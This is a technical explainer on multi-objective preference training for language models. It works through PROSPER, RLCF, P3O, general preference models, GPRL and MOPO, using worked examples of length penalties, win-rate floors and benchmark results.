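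Correctness fits the framework better, because a pass/fail result has no magnitude for a comparison to discard. A correct response beats a wrong one, and two responses with the same result tie. A policy that is correct with probability q therefore scores q/2 against a rival that is always correct, so a floor of 0.4 requires it to be correct at least 80% of the time. If the check instead counts passed tests, a response that passes nine out of ten gets the same score for beating one that passes eight as for beating one that passes none.

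The table entries don't have to be wins and losses. They can be any numbers between 0 and 1, provided that the scores for the two orders add up to one. If no response costs more than c_max, a developer could use

P_length(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + (c(y') − c(y))/(2c_max).

This preserves the size of the difference. With c_max at 1,000 tokens, a policy that averages 400 tokens scores 0.3 against an empty response, so a floor of 0.3 limits the mean length to 400 tokens. A developer could also impose that limit directly. But the token limit that a floor sets depends on the developer's choice of c_max. If c_max were 2,000, the same floor would allow an average of 800 tokens.

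## Training a language model on its weakest criterion

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues adapt the Blackwell winner to language models by working from sampled responses instead of a full table of win probabilities. Their algorithm, PROSPER, uses a checklist of criteria for each prompt, such as "Is the text concise?". A judge compares responses on one criterion at a time, and the algorithm trains the model on the criterion where it currently does worst.

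### A restrained opponent

Let P_k(π ≻ π') be the probability that π beats π' on item k. For each prompt, the opponent picks both an item and a policy π', and it pays a charge for moving away from the reference policy. The value of π is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

V(π) = minimum over k and π' of [P_k(π ≻ π') + β·KL(π', π_ref)].

Zhang and colleagues call the policy with the highest average value over all prompts the maximum entropy Blackwell winner. In reward training, β limits how far the trained policy moves from the reference policy, but in this formula it limits the opponent instead. A small β allows a strong opponent, and a very large β leaves the opponent playing the reference policy. Nothing in the objective keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, although training starts there.

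The original objective lets the opponent put weights on the items. But a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest entry, so the opponent loses nothing by putting all the weight on one item. For that item, its best policy has an exact formula:

π'(y') ∝ π_ref(y')·exp(−P_k(π ≻ y')/β).

The opponent gives more probability to reference responses that π struggles to beat. Substituting this policy into the objective gives the value of π on item k,

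V_k(π) = −β·log E[exp(−P_k(π ≻ y')/β)],

where E averages over responses y' from the reference policy. V(π) is the smallest of these values. The developer therefore needs no second language model to play the opponent. PROSPER also doesn't need the minimax theorem, which fails with several criteria, because the trained policy always commits first and the formula supplies the reply.

### One training step

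Suppose a checklist has two items, accuracy and tone, and we sample two responses from the reference policy. On accuracy, the current policy beats the first response with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.7. On tone, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.50.

Against an unmodified reference policy, the averages are 0.55 for accuracy and 0.51 for tone, so tone is the weakest item. At β = 0.1, however, an opponent that targets accuracy plays the first reference response 95% of the time, which lowers the accuracy value to 0.46, while the tone value stays at 0.51. PROSPER therefore trains only on accuracy for this prompt until the next step.

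Each new response z gets a score g(z), its probability of beating this opponent on accuracy. If z beats the two reference responses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, its score is 0.60. If another response, z', beats them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its score is 0.51, because the opponent rarely plays the response that z' beats easily. The algorithm then fits the new policy by regression, so that as nearly as possible

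log(π_new(z)/π_old(z)) − log(π_new(z')/π_old(z')) = η(g(z) − g(z')),

where η sets the step size. The target in this example is 0.09η. A wider gap between the scores would call for a larger change, whereas a plain winner-and-loser label would treat both gaps alike.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that after T updates, at least one of the policies produced along the way has a value within

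O(√(1/T) + √(Cε))

of the best possible. The number ε bounds the mean squared error of the regression at every step. C is the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives a response and the probability that the reference policy gives it. The theorem therefore needs a reference policy that already gives good responses reasonably often.

The bound can be loose. Its second term in the proof is √(10Cε). If the best policy gives some response 100 times as often as the reference policy (C = 100), an ε of 0.0001 allows a loss of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

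The proof also assumes that training starts from a policy that gives every response equal probability, but PROSPER starts from the reference policy. This gap looks fixable, because the same argument works from the reference policy if log C replaces the logarithm of the number of responses. A bigger gap is that the theorem defines regression error relative to the exact scores g. In the experiments, the researchers estimated these scores from two responses from each policy, so an item could look weakest by chance.

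### How often judges contradict themselves

Before training, Zhang and colleagues measured cycles on 100 held-out prompts. They sampled several responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and had a judge compare every pair. One version of the judge gave a single verdict on the whole checklist, while the other judged each item separately.

With enough responses, both versions frequently produced cycles. Splitting the checklist into separate items made cycles less common, and one response beat all the others more often, though still not always. The remaining inconsistency therefore lies within single items.

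The share of prompts with a cycle depends heavily on the number of responses per prompt. Eight responses contain 56 groups of three. If each group had only a 2% chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, 68% of prompts would contain at least one. Many of these cycles might involve only weak responses, in which case a Condorcet winner could still exist.

### The baseline with weights

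PROSPER's main competitor in the experiments, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), uses a weighted sum. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCF and WildChecklists, a set of 130,000 user instructions, each with a checklist. A language model writes each checklist after seeing responses of varying quality, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

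In RLCF, a judge scores each response on every item from 0 to 100. When a program can check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the method averages the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. It then takes the weighted average over all items, and the response with the higher average is the preferred one in DPO training.

A weighted average can hide a failure on one item. Suppose three items have weights of 100, 100 and 75. A response that gets 95, 95 and 25 has a weighted average of 75.9, so it scores higher than one that gets 75 on all three.

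The program checks had mixed effects. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the trained 7-billion-parameter instruct model met all the constraints 75.3% of the time with program checks and 73.8% without them. When training started from the base model, which had no instruction training, the program checks lowered the figure from 55.3% to 51.7%.

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that models sometimes learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so they gave every checklist an extra item. This item covers, among other things, whether the response avoids excessive or off-topic information.

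### Results for PROSPER

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on WildChecklists. Their judge, Qwen3-14B, rated each pair of responses ten times per item on a five-point scale, with the order swapped in half the ratings. Training used no length penalty and no verifiable reward. The closest thing to a length penalty was an instruction to the judge to consider whether responses contained excessive or off-topic information.

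The table gives the 7B results. "Joint verdict" is PROSPER with a single judgment on the whole checklist. "Fixed opponent" still trains on the weakest item, but compares responses with the unmodified reference policy. Style control adjusts Arena-Hard scores for features such as length and formatting. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions when a program can check the result.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval |
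|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.32 | 71.16 |
| RLCF, new run | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.24 | 67.83 |
| RLCF, original release | 42.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 28.08 | 67.83 |
| PROSPER, joint verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.21 | 69.87 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.64 | 73.75 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.61 | 69.50 |

PROSPER has the highest scores on Arena-Hard, but style control cuts its gain over the starting model from 6.8 points to 1.9. The researchers also used Arena-Hard to decide what share of response pairs to keep for training (15% in the first round and 17% in the second), so these scores may be slightly too high.

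On length-controlled AlpacaEval, PROSPER leads the new run of RLCF by 20.4 points but the original release by only 9.5. Zhang and colleagues describe the two versions of RLCF as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of almost 11 points. The new run scores higher than the original on plain AlpacaEval but lower when length is controlled for, which suggests that its answers are longer.

The joint verdict scored slightly higher than separate items on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 38.21 against 37.61. At 3B, separate items scored much higher, 20.94 against 7.4. The 3B model scored 12.79 before training and 11.62 with RLCF. On Arena-Hard, the 3B PROSPER model scored 26.0, against 22.8 for RLCF and 20.6 before training. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much of the reversal between model sizes is noise.

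On IFEval, the 7B PROSPER model's score fell from 71.16 to 69.50, while the score of the version with a fixed opponent rose to 73.75. Training against a stronger opponent therefore seems to have helped with open-ended chat, but not with instructions that a program can check. The average score across IFEval and four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than a point at both model sizes.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of replacing a weighted average with a minimum, because PROSPER's judge also compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one alone, as RLCF's does. A run that kept the pairwise comparisons but took a weighted average of the items would isolate this effect, but the paper doesn't include one.

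Judging used by far the most compute. For each model in each of the two rounds, it took about 50 hours on 16 H100 processors, while training took 3 hours on 8 processors.

### Items that stop or absorb training

PROSPER has no weights, so developers control training mainly by choosing which items to include. Listing an item twice, which would double its influence in a weighted sum, changes nothing in PROSPER because a duplicate can't lower the minimum.

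An item that makes no difference between responses can stop training. One prompt in WildChecklists asks for a sentence with the word "dense", and an item checks that the word is there. If every response contains it, every comparison on this item is a tie and its value is 0.5 whatever the policy does. As soon as the policy's values on all the other items rise above 0.5, this item becomes the weakest. All responses then get the same score g, and the regression target asks for no change. An impossible item that every response fails has the same effect. In a weighted sum, such an item would add the same amount to every total and cancel out. (A developer could avoid the problem by skipping items on which all the sampled responses tie.)

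Items that the model can satisfy only by luck are worse. Suppose the reference policy guesses the answer to a puzzle correctly 10% of the time, and training can't improve on that. At β = 0.1, the item's value stays at 0.27. An item that the reference policy satisfies half the time starts higher, at 0.32, so PROSPER would keep training on the puzzle and never get to the item it could improve.

### Adding "is shorter" to the checklist

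A developer who wants shorter responses could add the item "is shorter". It will often conflict with another item, such as "is more detailed". Suppose the model can write either a detailed answer of 600 tokens or a brief one of 200. The detailed answer always wins on detail and the brief one always wins on brevity. The reference policy writes the detailed answer 90% of the time, for a mean length of 560 tokens. From the formula for V_k, we can calculate which mixture has the highest value:

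| β | Share of detailed answers | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 559 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 486 |
| 0.01 | 52% | 409 |

Reducing β moves the policy from the reference mixture towards an even one, so its effect on length depends on the reference policy. In this case it shortens responses, but if the reference policy wrote the brief answer 90% of the time, reducing β to 0.1 would increase the mean length from about 240 tokens to 314.

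The conflict also affects items that have nothing to do with length. At β = 0.1, the values for detail and brevity are both 0.37 at the optimum, and no policy can raise both. If an accuracy item is added and the reference policy is right 80% of the time for both kinds of answer, the accuracy value falls below 0.37 only when the trained policy is right less than 69% of the time. Above 69%, the objective does not distinguish a policy that is right 70% of the time from one that is always right. With a weighted sum, every gain in accuracy would still count.

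PROSPER treats all items equally, but a developer could regain control over the balance between them by subtracting a different floor b_k from each value V_k before looking for the smallest. The closed form for the opponent doesn't change, because subtracting a constant doesn't affect which responses it prefers. In the example, raising the floor for brevity by 0.1 lowers the share of detailed answers by 10 percentage points, so at β = 0.1 the mean length falls from 486 tokens to 446. Zhang and colleagues don't test this variant.

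β also determines how rare a response the opponent can use. It can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gives an empty answer once in a million times, the opponent can give it about 2% of the time at most. An "is shorter" item therefore doesn't force the policy to compete with empty answers, as it could if the opponent were unrestricted.

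In practice, sampling restricts the opponent further. With two reference responses per prompt, it can at most play the harder one every time, however small β is. The paper doesn't report the β used in its experiments, so we can't tell how close the opponent came to that limit.

### Pessimism over preference models

A policy can also train against the worst of several judges instead of the worst of several items. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) does this because a preference model learned from limited data can be badly wrong about unfamiliar responses. The judges are all the preference models that fit the recorded choices nearly as well as the best one, and the policy has to do well under the least favourable of them.

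An unrestricted opponent can also push the policy toward responses that the data don't support. Suppose the data show that A always beats B but include no comparisons with a third response, C. The opponent can play C and pick a preference model in which C beats everything. Without a KL penalty, the policy's best defence is to play C half the time. Gupta and colleagues therefore limit the opponent to responses that the data cover well. They prove that the resulting policy is preferred to any well-covered rival at least half the time, minus an error that grows with the disagreement among the plausible preference models.

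The practical algorithm, P3O, approximates this restriction with KL terms, which give the same kind of closed-form opponent as in PROSPER. P3O uses a looser bound instead of computing with that formula directly, and in this bound the opponent is a moving average of the policy's earlier versions. Meanwhile, it keeps updating the preference model to lower the policy's win probability, with a penalty for departing from the model's original predictions.

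P3O limited the growth in output length without using a length penalty. On a task of writing helpful replies, a version of Nash learning without pessimism produced responses about 40–50% longer than P3O's, and over half of them were formatted as lists. On summarisation, P3O's summaries stayed close to the average length of the preferred summaries in the data, while the methods without pessimism produced longer ones.

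The result of the quality comparison depends on the evaluator's instructions. For helpful replies, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the Nash-learning model over P3O 67% of the time. When the instructions asked for replies that were helpful but not overly verbose, it chose P3O 59% of the time. On summarisation, P3O won 66% of comparisons, but the instructions described a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries".

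Pessimism can reduce length only where the data leave the preference for long answers uncertain. If the data clearly show that people prefer longer answers, every plausible preference model will predict this, and the policy will still write them. The developer can adjust how far the preference model may depart from its original predictions, but this doesn't directly control length.

Considering every plausible preference model is also computationally harder than considering every item on a short checklist, which PROSPER can do one item at a time. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) allow any preference model within a set distance of the estimated one. They point out that finding the worst case in such a set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so they solve an approximate game with separate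 players for the policy, its rival, the preference model and the penalty that keeps that model within the set. External judges preferred their policy to Nash-MD in five of six summarisation set-ups.

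## Rescaling preference dimensions learned from data

PROSPER needs a written checklist and a judge who compares responses on every item. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the General Preference Model, which instead learns several dimensions of preference from ordinary data, where judges only picked the better of two responses. Developers can add a penalty inside the model's formula for the win probability, and training algorithms can use its dimensions as separate scores.

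### Scoring pairs with vectors

The model reads a prompt x and one response, and outputs a vector of 2k numbers, which we can split into k pairs. Suppose one of these pairs is (a, b) for response y and (a', b') for response y'. The score of y against y' on this pair is

ab' − ba'.

Like the payoff of the penalised preference game, this score is antisymmetric. Each pair of numbers, scored by this rule, is a block, and each block is one dimension of preference. The total score is a weighted sum over the blocks:

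s(y, y') = λ₁(x)s₁(y, y') + … + λₖ(x)sₖ(y, y'), with P(y ≻ y') = σ(s(y, y')).

The total is therefore the log-odds of winning. The model calculates the weights λ_l(x) from the prompt alone, so it can weight a dimension differently for a coding question than for a poem.

A single block can represent a cycle. If we place A, B and C 120 degrees apart on a circle, each scores 0.87 (the sine of 120 degrees) against the next. Multiplying this score by a weight of 0.98 gives log-odds of 0.85, which corresponds to the win probability of 0.7 from the earlier example.

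Bradley–Terry is the special case with one block and the vector (r(y), 1). The score is then r(y)·1 − 1·r(y'), the difference in rewards.

The model needs less computation than a judge that reads two responses at a time, because it processes each response only once. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes eight passes instead of 28. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons isn't much higher than that of a scalar reward model, at least at 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, Zhang and colleagues report 91.9% for the model and 90.6% for the scalar one. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report 70.1% for both on the newer RewardBench 2.

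### A penalty as one more block

To add a length penalty, a developer can append a block with the vector (−λc(y), 1), where λ without a subscript is still the penalty's weight. By the same arithmetic as for Bradley–Terry, this block contributes −λ(c(y) − c(y')), so

log-odds after the penalty = log-odds before − λ(c(y) − c(y')).

In the penalised preference game, the developer subtracted the cost difference from the win probability. Subtracting it from the log-odds instead keeps the win probability between 0 and 1, so the effect levels off. The table shows how often a longer response wins at λ = 0.5 per hundred tokens. Each column starts from a different win probability before the penalty.

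| Extra tokens | 50% before penalty | 88% before penalty | 98% before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 400 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 5% | 27% |
| 2,000 | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% |

If the two responses are equally good, the first 400 extra tokens lower the longer one's win probability by 38 percentage points, while the second thousand lower it by less than one. Training on win probabilities would therefore barely reward cutting 100 tokens from a response that is already 2,000 tokens too long. Training on the log-odds avoids this, because each extra token lowers them by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues' training method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), uses the log-odds.

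Unlike a penalty on the win probability, a penalty inside the log-odds can't turn Bradley–Terry preferences into a cycle, because the log-odds become a difference between two totals of the form r(y) − λc(y), the weighted sum from ordinary reward training. But if the preferences already form a cycle, the penalty can leave the average length unchanged. In the cycle of 600, 400 and 200 tokens, without KL regularisation, the mean stays at 400 tokens until λ reaches about 0.42 and then drops to 200. By our calculation, this happens whether the payoff is the win probability or the log-odds.

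### Keeping the penalty outside the normalised vector

Zhang and colleagues scale every response's vector to length 1, which keeps training stable. This also caps the total score at the largest weight λ_l(x), so a developer knows how large a penalty must be to enforce a safety rule, as in the penalised preference game. During training, the model divides the score by 0.1 before converting it to a probability, so with weights of 1 the log-odds lie between −10 and 10. On that scale, any penalty above 10 makes a compliant response beat a violating one more than half the time.

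The penalty block has to stay outside this scaling. If a developer appended it first and then rescaled the whole vector, the rescaling would divide the preference score and the penalty for each pair of responses by the same number. The winner wouldn't change, but the strength of the preference would. With λ = 0.5 per hundred tokens, the divisor is about 6 for responses of 200 and 600 tokens, and about 122 for responses of 2,000 and 2,400 tokens. Comparisons between long responses would therefore become near-ties, even when one response was much better.

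Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model already has a place for such a term. It adds a scalar reward difference to the score from the normalised vectors, with a fixed weight on each part. The researchers wanted the model to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. One block can't do this, because the responses that a given response beats all lie within half of the circle, where they have a consistent order and so can't form a cycle. More blocks help, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of them is enough for every cycle. Giving the response a large enough scalar reward works for any cycle.

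Their scalar part is learned from the same comparisons as the vectors, and they don't test a length or safety penalty. In training round t, they give the scalar part a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the vector part a weight of 1 − 1/√t, so the first round uses only the scalar part. By the third round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. With a 2-billion-parameter preference model, this schedule raised the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 1.75 points, to 44.75%. The vectors should average zero if they capture only cycles, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so lowering the vector part's weight probably also removes some of the ordinary ranking by quality.

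### Longer answers from general preference training

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with GPO and with a related method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO). In each round, the model writes several responses per prompt, and training raises the probability of those that do well against the others. SPPO measures how well a response does by win probability, and GPO by log-odds.

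With an 8-billion-parameter General Preference Model, the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2.0 grew from 1,959 to 2,385 under SPPO and to 3,249 under GPO. With a Bradley–Terry model of the same size, it was 1,948 under SPPO and 1,969 under GPO. The general model gave slightly higher raw win rates but lower length-controlled ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better at recognising comprehensive answers, which tend to be long. It may also just have learned to favour length.

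They tried to correct this by dividing each change in log-probability by the length of the response. In the first round with a 2-billion-parameter preference model, the average length was 2,112 with this correction and 2,102 without it. The length-controlled win rate, from the same automated judge, was 45.6% with the correction and 55.7% without it. The researchers say the correction can help, but these figures don't support that.

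(Both this paper and the next one label these lengths as tokens, but they are probably characters. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports AlpacaEval lengths in characters, and the model in the next experiment trained on responses of at most 512 tokens, yet supposedly averaged 1,600.)

### Normalising each dimension separately

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, combined the General Preference Model with GRPO. Their method, GPRL, samples eight responses to a prompt and computes their vectors with a preference model that stays fixed during training. It then proceeds as follows:

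1. On each dimension, it averages a response's scores against the seven others.
2. It divides these averages by their standard deviation within the group, separately for each dimension. (It also subtracts the group mean, but antisymmetry makes that zero anyway.)
3. It multiplies each result by the dimension's weight and adds them up. The total is the response's advantage in an otherwise ordinary GRPO update.

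Suppose three responses have average scores of 0.6, 0 and −0.6 on the first dimension, and −0.06, 0 and 0.06 on the second. If we add the raw scores, the first response has the highest total, 0.54. If we normalise each dimension separately before adding, the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 on the first dimension and −1.22, 0 and 1.22 on the second, so they cancel. A dimension therefore can't dominate just because its scores are more spread out. But as in GRPO, dividing by a small standard deviation can magnify noise.

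Normalising both dimensions together wouldn't have this effect. Dividing all six scores by their common standard deviation would give the first response an advantage of 1.55 and the third an advantage of −1.55.

At each step, GPRL also computes each dimension's share of the total variance of scores and uses the KL divergence to measure how far these shares have moved from their starting values. If the divergence exceeds 0.2, GPRL lowers the weights of dimensions whose shares have grown, raises the others, and strengthens the KL penalty.

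Suppose three dimensions start with equal shares and the first grows to 70%, leaving 15% for each of the others. The divergence is then 0.28, which triggers the monitor. With the published settings, one correction multiplies the first dimension's weight by 0.56 and the others by 1.22, and raises the KL strength from 0.01 to 0.015. These changes gradually fade once the shares return towards their starting values.

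Umer and colleagues expect variance to concentrate on a dimension that the policy is exploiting. That seems plausible early on, when some responses have found the exploit and others haven't. But if every response becomes equally verbose, verbosity's share of the variance would fall, and the monitor could then raise the weight on verbosity.

### Results from Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with 8-billion-parameter reward or preference models and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The General Preference Model in the GPRL runs has three dimensions unless the table gives another number.

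| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley–Terry reward | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
| SPPO, General Preference Model | 39.45% | 41.64% | 2,385 |
| GPO, General Preference Model | 38.98% | 41.54% | 3,249 |
| GPRL, one dimension | 44.21% | 41.07% | 1,738 |
| GPRL, two dimensions | 51.86% | 45.92% | 1,671 |
| GPRL, one normalisation for all dimensions | 52.34% | 47.86% | 2,104 |
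| GPRL | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

GPRL has the highest win rates and the shortest answers, without a length penalty. Using only one dimension removes most of the gain over GRPO. Normalising all dimensions together lowers win rates by about 4 points and makes answers about 30% longer, which supports the idea that a length-related dimension had been dominating. Using four or six dimensions gives slightly worse results than using three.

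The comparison with GRPO is more informative, because both methods started from the same model and trained on the same prompts. The SPPO and GPO figures match those published by Zhang and colleagues, so they seem to come from those earlier experiments. The extra length of SPPO and GPO responses may therefore partly reflect other differences in training.

Automated judges produced all these scores. Controlling for length usually makes such scores more reliable. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that it raised their correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But it can still overrate short answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), concise answers from GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 35%, but won only 11% of comparisons judged by humans. This effect could explain some of GPRL's 14.6-point length-controlled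 lead over GRPO. It can't explain GPRL's 7.8-point lead in raw win rate, which a bias towards long answers would, if anything, have reduced.

GPRL also scored higher than GRPO on other benchmarks, though the results are less striking. It scored 8.33 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.69 for GRPO, and 37.98 on WildBench, a set of real user requests, compared with 35.41 for GRPO.

Umer and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen3-8B with GPRL, and report large improvements over the original models. They didn't run the competing methods on these models, so the controlled comparison covers only one base model. All the preference models learned from one dataset, Skywork-Reward, and the best number of dimensions may differ for other data.

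### How much the monitor contributed

The next table shows the length-controlled win rate after each pass through the training prompts, with the same 8-billion-parameter preference model.

| Monitor | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.74% | 55.92% | 52.84% | 51.46% | 47.82% |
| On | 49.83% | 53.96% | 56.51% | 56.84% | 56.47% |

Performance levels off with the monitor, but without it, performance peaks and then falls, as often happens when a policy exploits its reward. The pattern by the fifth pass is unlikely to be noise, and a 2-billion-parameter preference model produced a similar one.

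The 3.67-point gain after the third pass is harder to interpret. The run without the monitor ended that pass with a divergence of 0.11, well below the 0.2 that triggers a correction. The divergence may have temporarily risen above 0.2 during training, but the published figures don't show this. After the second pass, the run with the monitor was 2 points behind. The tables give one score per setting with no error bars, so some of these differences may be variation between runs.

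Lowering the monitor's threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 also cut the average length from 1,600 to 1,538, and turning the monitor off raised it to 1,742. But the lower threshold reduced the win rate to 52.44%, so lowering it isn't a good way to control length.

### Still a weighted sum within the group

Umer and colleagues argue that a scalar reward is unsuited to judging quality because a policy will exploit whichever aspect the score is most sensitive to. GPRL keeps its dimensions separate for longer than GRPO does, but its last step adds them into one number per response, and the update depends only on that number. If we gave these totals to GRPO as rewards and skipped its usual division by the standard deviation, the update would be the same.

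GPRL allows the weights to depend on the prompt, but the researchers set them all to 1 in the reported runs. Apart from the monitor's corrections, the advantage was therefore a plain sum of three normalised scores, and the experiments don't test prompt-dependent weights.

These scores, like win rates, depend on the rest of the group, while fixed scalar rewards do not. The normalisation also makes the trade-off between dimensions vary from group to group.

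Umer and colleagues support their argument with a proposition about single-axis exploitation, which compares a balanced policy with one that does better on one dimension and worse on all the others. GPRL gives the balanced policy the higher advantage if its weighted lead on the other dimensions is larger than its weighted deficit on the exploited one. This is true of any weighted sum. The proof contrasts GPRL with a scalar reward that already ranks the exploiting policy higher, but a scalar reward made by adding up several good scores need not rank it higher.

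Separate normalisation makes the condition easier to meet, because it limits what one dimension can contribute. In a group of eight, no response can be more than √7, or about 2.65, standard deviations above the mean. But this limit doesn't rule out exploitation. With three equally weighted dimensions, a response could score 2.65 on verbosity and −1 on each of the other two. Its total advantage would be 0.65, so training would still make it more likely.

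### Dimensions without names

In an ordinary weighted sum, a developer who wants shorter answers raises the weight on length, but GPRL has no dimension for length alone. Umer and colleagues describe its three dimensions as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. Lowering the weight on the first would weaken the preference for helpful answers as well as any effect that dimension has on length.

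The preferences don't even determine the dimensions. Suppose all weights are equal, and p and q are the pairs of numbers for two dimensions in a response's vector. If we replace them with (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 in every response's vector, the total score of every comparison and the length of every vector stay the same, but the scores on the individual dimensions can change completely. GPRL could therefore make different updates with two preference models that agree on every comparison, because it normalises each dimension separately. A developer who worked out what each dimension meant might have to do so again after retraining the preference model.

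One remedy is to add a length dimension to GPRL by hand, although Umer and colleagues don't test this. If the developer uses the block (−λc(y), 1), the normalisation cancels λ, so the developer can only adjust the penalty through the dimension's weight in the final sum. The penalty per token still varies between groups. With a weight of 0.5, being one standard deviation shorter than another response offsets being half a standard deviation worse on a dimension with weight 1. One standard deviation of length could be 10 tokens in a group of similar lengths and 500 in a more varied one. A developer who wants a constant penalty per token has to add the length penalty after the normalisation.

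The sign also needs checking, because GPRL's formula for a block, as printed, is ba' − ab', the reverse of the formula used above. Training can adapt to either order for learned dimensions, but for a length block added by hand, the reversed order would turn the penalty into a reward for longer answers.

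## Setting limits on secondary objectives instead of weights

Developers often know what result they want, such as answers that average at most 300 tokens, but not which weight will produce it. In constrained training, they state the limit and the algorithm looks for the weight. With a scalar reward, the problem is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[c(y)] ≤ L,

where L is the limit on the mean cost. The usual method trains on the weighted sum r(y) − λc(y), but keeps adjusting λ:

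λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[c] − L)).

Here η is a step size. λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is strictly within it, but never below zero. Mathematicians call this weight a Lagrange multiplier.

In the earlier example of three equally rewarded responses of 600, 400 and 200 tokens, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the mean length reaches 300 tokens at λ ≈ 0.42. A developer could find this value by trial and error, but would have to search again after changing β or the reward model. Adjusting the multiplier during training finds the value in a single run.

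### Floors on win rates

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to comparisons. Their method, MOPO, maximises the win rate on a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the win rate on every other objective above a floor b. It measures all win rates against a fixed policy π₀, which wrote the responses in the training data. With one secondary objective, the solution for a given multiplier is

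π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((P₁(y ≻ π₀) + λP₂(y ≻ π₀))/τ),

where P₁ is the win probability on the primary objective and P₂ is the one on the secondary objective.

Suppose the secondary objective is a safety check and π₀ passes it 70% of the time. A policy that passes with probability q then has a safety win rate of 0.5 + (q − 0.7)/2. A floor of 0.6 requires it to pass at least 90% of the time, and no policy can meet a floor above 0.65.

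Win rates estimated from limited data contain errors, so a policy may meet the floor in the data but fall below it in use. MOPO therefore applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate. It reweights the responses to minimize the secondary win rate, while keeping the reweighted distribution within a KL divergence of ε from the reference policy. The published setting, ε = 0.15, is quite cautious. If the policy equals the reference policy, and half its responses always win on safety and half always lose, the estimate falls from 50% to 23%.

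Choosing the floor is harder. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, the result lies on the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. But the condition requires re-evaluating all the policies at every step, and the proof assumes a scalar reward behind each objective, although the algorithm doesn't use one.

In practice, they reset the floor every 500 steps to 0.9995 times the win rate of an earlier policy. If that policy won 40% of safety comparisons, the new floor is 39.98%. They also replace the reference policy with the earlier policy, so the KL penalty no longer limits the total distance from the starting model. With this schedule, the final safety level depends on how training goes, and the developer doesn't choose it directly.

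Two formulas in the MOPO paper are worth checking before implementing the method. The formula for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) omits the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At the published τ of 0.08, with λ = 0 and all win rates at 0.5, the ratio is about 190 instead of 1. The estimated secondary win rate is then 95 instead of 0.5, so every floor looks satisfied and the multiplier stays at zero. In the training loss for the pessimistic estimate, the exponent has the opposite sign from the one in the derivation, which would make the estimate optimistic. The code used for the experiments may not have these problems.

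### The toy problem

To motivate limits, Agnihotri and colleagues construct a problem in which a prompt x and a response y are both numbers between 0 and 1. They use two pairs of rewards:

- Pair A: r₁ = e^x + √y − y and r₂ = −sin x − y².
- Pair B: r₁ = (x + y)² and r₂ = log((1 + x)/(1 + y)).

They generate Bradley–Terry preferences from these rewards and train policies with DPO on four datasets. Two datasets each use labels from a single reward, the third keeps only the pairs on which both labels agree, and the fourth uses labels from a weighted sum. The policies trained on these datasets all miss large parts of the Pareto front, while choosing the response with the highest r₁ among those with r₂ ≥ b comes close to it.

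For pair A, this isn't really a failure of weights, because a developer could trace the whole front by trying many weights, each of which gives one point. The two rewards disagree only about values of y between 0 and 1/4, and each value in that range maximises the weighted sum for some weight.

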